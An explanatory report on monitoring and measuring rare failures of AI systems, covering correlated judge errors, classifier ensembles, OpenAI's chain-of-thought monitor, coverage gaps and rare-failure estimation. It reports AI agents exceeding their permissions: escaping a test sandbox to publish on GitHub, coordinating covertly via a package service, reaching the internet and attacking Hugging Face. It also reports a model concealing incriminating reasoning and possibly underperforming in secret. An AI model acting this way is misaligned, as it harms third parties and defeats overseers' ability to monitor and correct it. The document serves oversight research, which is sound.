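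Retraining a single guard was much more effective. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings. Its recall on held-out answered requests rose from 24% to 89%, with the threshold still set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. These requests came from the same sources and rewriting process as the training data. On 24 other benchmarks, average recall rose only from 44% to 55%. False alarms on harmless questions containing words such as "kill" rose from 0.4% to 9.4%.

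### Shared errors among language-model judges

Detectors based on language models may share mistakes because language models often make the same ones. On one leaderboard examined in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. When one model judges another, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A grader could confirm a detector's mistakes in the same way.

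Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language-model judges favour models similar to themselves. They also found, across more than 100 open models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this similarity into an equivalent number of independent judges. He asked nine models from seven families to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. For k judges:

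effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

By the variance formula for averages, the nine judges, with a correlation of 0.39, are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, but were right on only 91% of those.

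The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, Kohli used the test answers to identify the best judge, which a developer with few reliable labels could not do. The average judge on the main set was right only 67.5% of the time, so the vote still offered some protection against choosing a poor judge.

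The loss of independence varies with the judges and the task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies. Using a different kind of judge may not remove the correlation either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and models designed to return a decision instead of text.

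These experiments mostly concern ordinary questions and quality ratings, so their correlations do not apply directly to rare hazards. But they show that three language models from three companies should not count as three independent graders.

### Why developers' ensembles did better

Anthropic's probe and small classifier were both accurate, and the system averaged their scores and applied one threshold. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, most members did almost nothing to stop the search, yet each could block harmless prompts on its own. Karne's results also favour averaging the scores of two strong monitors over letting either one raise a flag. Adding the weak Llama Guard 3 to an average made the result worse.

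Anthropic's detectors also had more evidence because they scored the response along with the prompt, while Karne's monitors received only the request. An indirect request may look harmless even when the answer contains plain instructions.

Anthropic's experiment counted an attack as successful only if the model had produced a harmful response, so flagging requests that the model refused did not improve the score. Karne's objection to ordinary recall therefore does not undermine Anthropic's result. But Google DeepMind's comparison counted attack prompts whether or not Gemini would have answered them, so it does not show how much the cascade adds to Gemini's refusals.

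The developers' experiments used attacks collected in advance, which is a different weakness. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study looked almost impenetrable until they changed the method of attack. Anthropic's bounty let attackers adapt, but its results were too sparse to show a gain. The evidence therefore supports pairing two strong detectors that receive different information, but the size of the gain against an adaptive attacker is unknown.

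## OpenAI's monitor for coding agents, and gaps in coverage

A developer can give one strong reasoning model the whole record of an agent's work and have it flag anything suspicious, instead of combining several detectors. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents this way. In five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of records and rated no real session at its highest severity level. Later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents running without the company's reasoning monitors broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets.

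### How the monitor works

OpenAI described the monitor in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking. It receives all the messages in a session, the agent's tool calls and their results, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, the monitor assigns it a category and a severity level and alerts staff if it looks suspicious. OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams then investigate. They see only the suspicious sessions, which limits the intrusion on other employees' privacy.

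The chain of thought can clarify cases where an agent's actions are ambiguous, as in the earlier example of vulnerable code that looked like an ordinary mistake except for a sentence in the agent's notes. The monitor can also help OpenAI find the cause of a problem. In one case, an agent that had been denied access repeatedly tried to get around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged the attempts to get around the restriction. Rewording the instructions made similar incidents less common but did not eliminate them.

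Na's small classifier matched a larger reasoning guard on public safety benchmarks, but a long coding session is a very different input. An employee who worked on OpenAI's monitoring system said in an online discussion that the company runs several monitors on each record, including older models. Tarre reports no comparison between one monitor and several, so the March figures do not show what the additional monitors contribute.

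### What zero alerts mean

About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts in the five months, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate. Many of these came from OpenAI's own red-teaming. Even if every alert was false and the monitor examined only 10 million records, its false-alarm rate for such alerts would be 0.01%.

The highest level is meant for rare and serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming. If the monitor examined n records and has recall R for such cases, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on how often they occur:

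rate ≤ 3 / (n × R)

| Recall for the most serious cases | Upper bound per 10 million records |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |

The bound is tight only if recall is high, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses on real traffic. The formula also assumes that the monitor is equally likely to flag each serious case. If an agent always schemed in a way the monitor fails to recognise, recall for that kind of scheming would be zero, and no number of clean records would bound its rate.

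The monitor assigns the severity levels itself, which adds another uncertainty. Human reviewers could correct the level if it rated a serious case as moderate, but they would probably never see a case it rated as harmless.

The bound also applies only to the models and tasks that OpenAI monitored in those months. A new model may behave differently, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model whose training began after the March account.

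### Employee reports as a test of recall

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and others they had not. This is some evidence of high recall, but Tarre does not give the number of reports. If employees reported 10 sessions, the 95% lower confidence limit on the monitor's recall for such sessions would be 74%. With 100 reports, the limit would be 97%.

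Even many employee reports would provide little evidence about subtle misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehaved in 100 sessions, blatantly in 40 and subtly in 60. The monitor flags all 40 blatant cases and none of the subtle ones, and employees report 10 of the blatant cases. The monitor has then flagged everything that employees reported, but its recall is only 40%. Estimating missed hazards from the overlap between two detectors has the same problem when both recognise the same easy cases.

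Planted cases are a better test because the developer knows how many there are. OpenAI's red-teaming could provide this evidence, but the reported figures include only the alerts, not how many attempts the monitor missed. In a separate test, where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, the monitor performed perfectly. OpenAI notes that this test is easier than real use in several respects.

### A long-running model under observation

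OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access and monitored the model's behavior. In one incident, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated test environment and published the results publicly on GitHub. In another, each step looked acceptable, but the sequence led to an outcome that OpenAI would not have approved.

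OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that examines the whole record while the agent is still working. The monitor can pause the session. The March system examined sessions after they ended, which could be too late for an agent that works for days. OpenAI does not say whether a monitor or a person noticed the first incidents.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity, but another grader might have rated two of them as more severe. In one, the model tried without good reason to enter computing environments that belonged to other employees. In the other, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, though the command timed out.

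### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. Some agents had found a way to leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages, and others used the service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. OpenAI's accompanying technical report lists several warnings from other sources.

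| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later responded to the July 5 alert did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged network scanning, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
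| July 5 | After an outage, an alert led responders to a compromise of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack, which had taken place on July 11–13 | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the package service | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the attack on July 20 |

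Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June 27 alert is the clearest example. The security tool worked, and the responders identified the test and the message board two weeks before the breach, but the test continued.

### Whether the monitor would have helped

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, partly because many agents were involved. If a monitor had a 30% chance of flagging each of ten agents' records, and its misses were independent, it would flag at least one record 97% of the time. Recall for an incident can therefore be much higher than recall for a single record, unless the monitor makes the same mistake on every record.

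However, OpenAI improved its monitors' recall for these kinds of behaviour after investigating the incident, so the successful replay does not show that the earlier monitors would have caught the attack, or that the new ones would catch a different one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the replay. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that detecting misconduct in one record is not the same as raising useful alarms across millions, and concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection. The distinction is right, but the conclusion goes too far. The March system raised about seven moderate alerts a day, which is manageable, although OpenAI has yet to show that it can keep the number that low with the improved monitors and wider coverage.

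An alert also helps only if people act on it. The security tool had already given OpenAI two weeks' warning, so one more day's notice might have made no difference under the old procedures. OpenAI has since introduced the 30-minute pause rule described earlier, and it is building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

Other safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products might have prevented much of the harm. In preliminary tests, a model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they take effect would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Running the agent with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products also made it over a hundred times less prone to attack surrounding systems. Like the reasoning monitors, these safeguards were missing from the tests where the harm occurred.

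### How coverage limits recall

In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its traffic was unmonitored. But its monitoring had focused on coding use, not research work such as training and testing. In August, it described its earlier coverage of internal coding agents as "a significant majority", which sounds like less than 99.9%, though the two statements may refer to different things. Neither measures what share of hazards the monitor could have caught.

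If c is the share of all hazards that occur in monitored traffic and R is the monitor's recall there:

overall recall = c × R

Even a perfect monitor cannot raise overall recall above c. If hazards are equally common everywhere, leaving out 0.1% of traffic barely lowers recall. But developers often leave out unusual work, where hazards may be much more common. The table assumes that 99.9% of traffic is monitored.

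| How common hazards are in unmonitored traffic, relative to the rest | Share of hazards in monitored traffic | Overall recall of a 90% monitor | Overall recall of a perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 99.9% | 89.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 times as common | 90.9% | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 times as common | 50.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |

In the last case, replacing the 90% monitor with a perfect one would raise overall recall by only 5 percentage points, from 45% to 50%. Running the 90% monitor on the missing 0.1% of traffic would raise overall recall to 90%.

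The ExploitGym tests show how unevenly hazards can be spread. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

Adding detectors to an ensemble does not help if they all run on the same traffic, because they all miss everything outside it. In the joint-miss formula, this is a correlation of 1. Detectors that run in different places can catch what the others miss. OpenAI's security tools monitored networks and accounts in the research environment, so they could raise alarms about tests that its reasoning monitors did not cover.

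OpenAI has since required chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also applies similar monitoring when customers use Astra with tools, and this takes significant computing power.

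### Two gaps at Anthropic

Anthropic also had a gap in coverage, because its biology classifiers did not run on the contractor traffic mentioned earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap covered 133 million exchanges over eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal tests reportedly turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so nobody received a warning that could have revealed the mistake.

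The classifiers' recall on this traffic was zero, however well they performed elsewhere, and the results of Anthropic's bounties do not apply to it. If 1 in 10 million exchanges was hazardous, 133 million exchanges would include about 13 hazardous ones. The true rate is unknown, and contractors hired to give feedback on a model may be less likely than other users to ask for help with a weapon.

Anthropic reportedly searched the stored conversations afterwards with a newer model. Reviewers read 62 flagged conversations that had not come from red-teaming and found no useful help for an attacker. This is reassuring, but how much so depends on the search's recall and on which conversations Anthropic had kept. If it had kept all 133 million and the search had perfect recall, finding no hazards would put an upper bound of about 1 in 44 million on the hazard rate. At 50% recall, the bound would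 be about 1 in 22 million.

A search for past incidents can have the same weakness. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had caused three security incidents during cyber tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 records in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. But the search that selected these records had missed others with internet access. Anthropic found the overlooked records in August while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and scanning them revealed a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

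The original scan could therefore have found at most three of the four known incidents, even if it recognised every incident it examined. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many. Anthropic also reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended its routine offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

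### Astra's less revealing reasoning

Wider coverage helps only if the records still contain evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well the chain of thought supports monitoring.

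Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection. Astra could deliberately underperform in these tests without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that it concealed messages in ordinary-looking text. According to Transformer, OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it would probably fail to catch Astra underperforming covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety work it disliked. His concern deserves attention because of his position, but Transformer's account does not include evidence that Astra is doing this.

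The decline also makes other results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, if Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor flagged 80 cases, 40 flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and recall stayed at 80%, or that it misbehaved 100 times and recall fell to 40%.

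Tests that measure actions directly can help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI built one from the hardest ExploitGym tasks in which an agent could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This suggests that much of the drop in flags reflects better behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work.

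If an agent reveals less in its chain of thought, all monitors that depend on the chain of thought will lose recall together, and adding more of them will not restore it. A detector that examines only the agent's actions should be less affected. OpenAI's production monitoring for Astra uses several classifiers that check both reasoning and actions, but the announcement does not explain how the system combines their results. OpenAI could measure how much the system depends on the chain of thought by running the monitors on the same known incidents with and without it.

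## Finding and estimating rare failures before release

A detector has to recognise each hazardous output as it appears. Before release, a developer can also search for inputs that make a system fail and train the system on them, or estimate how often it will fail in use.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an attempt to build a text generator that almost never failed. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, it chose physical injuries in fiction, which ordinary people can recognise. Redwood wrote in a retrospective that it had originally wanted a system that never described an injury, as far as it could tell; the finished filter missed about one injury in a thousand.

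*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a language model received three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier then scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. If the score exceeded a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried again, up to 100 times.

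False alarms did little harm because the system could try again. The researchers lowered the threshold as far as they could without human judges clearly preferring the unfiltered stories. They discarded every sentence that scored above roughly 0.2%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. A chatbot could hardly use such a threshold, because a story can continue in many ways, but a chemist whose legitimate question triggers a filter still needs an answer to it.

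To measure the misses, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 random examples. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled the 391 cases where they disagreed. The examples included 2,447 injuries, and each of the four classifiers under test missed two or three of them. With two misses, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

The whole system's failure rate also depends on retries. For a battle scene, the filter might reject 19 of every 20 sentences, but the system would keep generating sentences until one passed. The researchers therefore gave each accepted sentence from such a scene a weight of 20. With these weights, the four versions of the system failed an estimated 2.2 to 4.9 times per 100,000 stories, compared with about 2,400 times without a filter.

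The four classifiers differed in how much adversarial training they had received. The first had none. For the others, the researchers added examples in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier scored as harmless. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these descriptions. In the third, contractors rewrote passages describing injuries, using software that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

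| How contractors searched | Average time to find a failure before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Even 26 minutes is much faster than random sampling. At 2.2 failures per 100,000 stories, a person reading one story a minute would need about 750 hours to find a failure. But the search times do not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use, because the contractors constructed unusual cases, many of them borderline. In one passage that got past the final classifier, a dead character met her father in the afterlife, which implied only that he had died earlier. Members of the research team, who used different tactics, still got direct descriptions of injuries past the filter.

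Adversarial training had no measurable effect on ordinary stories. The first and last classifiers each missed two injuries out of 2,447. A real improvement may have been too small to detect, since even 100,000 labelled examples were too few to distinguish between classifiers this reliable.

The passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well against the earlier ones, so most of the weaknesses had been there from the start. Averaging the four classifiers would probably not have fixed most of these failures. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a language model to write passages on which two classifiers disagreed. This worked poorly, partly because the disagreement often came from a false alarm rather than a missed injury.

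The researchers thought many of the remaining failures came from the limited ability of their classifiers, which had only 304 million parameters. They expected larger classifiers to do much better but still misunderstand some passages. They also called for stronger and more varied attacks, because training on one kind of attack gives little assurance about others.

Developers have since automated much of the search. Anthropic's October 2026 red-teaming system usually beat the best human attackers. Training on the failures a search finds still has uneven results. Karne's retrained guard model improved greatly on requests produced by the same rewriting process but only modestly on other benchmarks.

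### The cost of counting failures directly

A failed search does not show how rare a failure is. The obvious way to measure that is to sample many outputs and count the failures. If a model fails at a rate p, the number of outputs needed to estimate p with a relative standard error of w is about:

n = 1 / (p × w²)

Suppose p is 1 in 100,000. A developer would have to grade about 1.1 million outputs, which should include about 11 failures, to estimate it with a standard error of 30% of p. At one minute per output, this would take one person about nine years. A standard error of 10% would require 10 million outputs and 83 years. The developer would need about 300,000 outputs without a failure just to show that p is below 1 in 100,000.

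A smaller test can make the model look safer than it is. A sample of 10,000 outputs from this model has a 90% chance of containing no failures, but 10 million outputs in deployment would contain about 100 failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, make a similar point about benchmarks on which models score almost perfectly. A model that is right 99.9% of the time may look about as good as one that is right 99.999% of the time, although it fails 100 times as often.

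### Estimating failures too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways to estimate such rates with far fewer samples. Wu and Hilton used three small language models and drew each input token independently from a known distribution. They counted it as a "failure" when the model chose one particular token as its next output. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true failure probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

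The first approach was importance sampling, applied here to a model's inputs instead of to outputs awaiting review. It oversamples inputs that are likely to cause the failure. Suppose that a certain word appears in 1 in 100,000 prompts and makes the model fail 10% of the time. The failure rate is then 1 in a million. If half of 1,000 sampled prompts contain the word, about 50 will cause a failure. Prompts with the word are 50,000 times as common in the sample as in real use, so each failure gets a weight of 1/50,000. The weights of the 50 failures add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 prompts gives an estimate of 1 in a million.

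Wu and Hilton tested two ways of choosing the inputs. One raises the probability of individual tokens that push the model towards the target output, but still draws each token independently. The other starts with an input and repeatedly changes one token, favouring changes that make the target output more likely. It can therefore exploit combinations of tokens. It did better than the independent method on the larger models but worse on the smaller ones.

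Importance sampling assumes that the sampler can find all the important ways to fail. If a second word also triggers the failure but the sampler almost never uses it, the estimate will usually be too low, however many prompts the developer tests.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the failure rate without finding a single failure. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its activations and calculates how often they would reach values that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the activations at the end of the network into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent, so it can combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other.

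For example, suppose a failure requires both parts to be unusually high, and each is high for 1 in 1,000 inputs. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, each part will be high about ten times, but probably never both for the same input. Combining every first part with every second part gives 100 million artificial cases, about 100 of which are failures, so the estimate is 1 in a million. This is correct if the two parts are independent. But parts can be uncorrelated overall and still reach extreme values together, in which case the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

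A simpler version assumed that the gap between the target token's score and the highest score followed a normal distribution. It was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The version that recombined activations did better, and both forms of importance sampling did better still. Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with curves fitted to the known probabilities, but a developer would not have those probabilities for a real hazard. The failures they studied were also single tokens, which are much simpler than a set of dangerous instructions or a long sequence of actions by an agent.

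Importance sampling performed best in these tests, but it shares red-teaming's basic weakness of having to find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input into a code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for more work on methods that estimate probabilities without finding such inputs, because no search can cover every possible input.

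Developers could also use these estimates in training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, because the estimate comes from inputs that cause failures. Training a model to lower an estimate based on activations could reduce failures that no search has found. A related method, latent adversarial training, changes a model's activations directly and trains it to behave well despite the change, so the developer does not have to find a prompt with the same effect.

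### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A prompt may cause a failure only some of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Even if a test of 1,000 prompts produces no failures, these probabilities can show that some prompts were more likely to cause one than others. The researchers use the highest elicitation probabilities in the test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

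They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large or small observations, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If one prompt in n has a score of at least ψ, then for large n:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n. In terms of the original probabilities, this means −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

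Suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 1%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have one of at least 5%. Then −log p falls from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65. Extending the pattern gives the following forecast:

| Riskiest prompts | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3.00 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1.95 | 14% |
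| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 28% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, this rose to 86%. Only 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

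A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of the 28% of forecasts outside that range must have been wrong by several powers of ten. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other way to give the same help. A smaller experiment sampled full answers and checked them for keywords. Its forecasts were much closer, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten.

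Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when a model answers each prompt once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but they can fail even when this is true. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), the method usually overestimates risk but may underestimate it when the test set misses a rare kind of prompt with a high failure rate. For instance, if 1 in 10,000 prompts uses a jailbreak that works 90% of the time, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of them. The line fitted to the other prompts would then not account for the jailbreak.

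### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Two papers from 2026 make a model less safe to estimate how often the original model fails on a particular prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues first showed why a single answer is weak evidence of this rate. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, and compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 random ones.

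| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model graded these answers, and the right-hand column is very sensitive to its mistakes. If it wrongly labelled 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if none did. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower than that, but some of the apparent failures may still be grading errors.

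Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the outputs to avoid sampling 10,000 answers per request. They created an unsafe version of each model by activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations as it generates an answer. These numbers come from the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

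Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of these answers. Of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated failure rate is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would include no failures 95% of the time.

If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore blended the two versions' token probabilities and switched to the original model after the first part of each answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could measure rates of about 1 in 10,000.

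The checks used 10,000 direct samples per request and left out requests whose samples contained no failures, so they offer little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000. For one request, the estimated failure rate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the probability of a harmful answer by more than any likely estimation error. When another model paraphrased a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to risk in deployment. Angell and colleagues had more success using estimates for 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the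 same questions, which would make the prediction easier.

### Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) described a way to estimate how often a model still fails after safety training. Its main example was a version of the model Qwen3-8B trained to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The model failed if it wrote an ordinary equality test instead. A test of 2,000 answers typically contained no failures, both before and after the training.

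The method compares the probabilities that the two versions of the model give to each possible next token. It then reverses the effect of the training by a chosen amount, α:

log p(α) = log p(before) + α × [log p(before) − log p(after)] − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and 0 gives the model before training. Higher values give artificial models that fail more often. If training reduced the probability of an unsafe token from 1% to 0.1%, each increase of 1 in α multiplies the odds of that token by about 10. Its probability would then be about 9% at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

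Reichherzer and colleagues measured the failure rate at four high values of α, using 4,096 graded answers in total. The logarithms of the four rates lay close to a straight line. Extending this line down to the original and trained models gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of the rates found by direct sampling, which took about 87 times as many answers. The researchers admit that this accuracy was partly luck. The line already failed to fit at two higher values of α, and nothing guaranteed that the trend would stay linear at lower ones.

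Pernice and Aranguri used a similar method earlier on a smaller Qwen model, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. ALE improves on it mainly by needing only one set of graded answers. It first samples ungraded answers at many values of α and measures how far each artificial model has moved from the original. It uses these measurements to estimate a value of α at which failures are common but the line is still roughly straight. The developer then grades about 1,000 answers at that value.

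A single failure rate gives a point but no slope. To find the slope, the researchers use the fact that the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that fail. The slope of its logarithm therefore equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the sampled failures change with α. The model's token probabilities are enough to calculate this. If s is the slope and α* the value of α where the developer measured the failure rate, the estimate for any other α is:

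failure rate at α = (failure rate at α*) × e^(s × (α − α*))

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed at α* = 4.5. If the slope were 1.7, the estimated rate for the trained model, at α = −1, would be 0.12 × e^(−9.35), or about 1 in 100,000. Over this distance, small errors in the slope change the estimate greatly; a slope of 1.5 would make it about three times as high.

In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, which was sometimes only a few in 100,000. These results are better evidence for the method than the main example. The researchers also compared ALE with importance sampling, using Angell and colleagues' criterion to choose where to sample. They kept their own way of making the model less safe, so this was not a full test of the April method.

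| Measure | ALE | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on single lines of code | 1.36-fold | 1.19-fold |
| Answers graded for these | 14,300 | 56,100 |
| Typical error on whole functions | 1.39-fold | 1.42-fold |
| Answers graded for these | 7,200 | 20,700 |
| Largest error on whole functions | 8 times too low | About 60 times too low |

Importance sampling can give weight only to failures that appear in the sample, so it made its largest errors when the less safe model rarely wrote the kinds of faulty code that the trained model produced. ALE avoided the worst errors by extending a trend instead, but the trend can also be misleading, as the eightfold underestimate shows. All the tests used one base model and fixed prompts for short pieces of code, so it is unclear how well the method would work for agents or for help with weapons. Both 2026 methods also need detailed access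 to the model, which outside evaluators of a commercial system may not have.

### What an estimate adds to a detector

An estimate can help a developer decide whether to release a model, or whether additional safety training has worked. It also provides the base rate needed to predict a detector's precision. If R is the detector's recall:

hazardous outputs that get through = number of outputs × failure rate × (1 − R)

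With 10 million outputs, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and a recall of 90%, about ten hazardous outputs would get through. If this is too many, the developer can delay the release or improve the safeguards before anyone is harmed. But if the failure rate could be three times higher or lower, between about 3 and 30 could get through.

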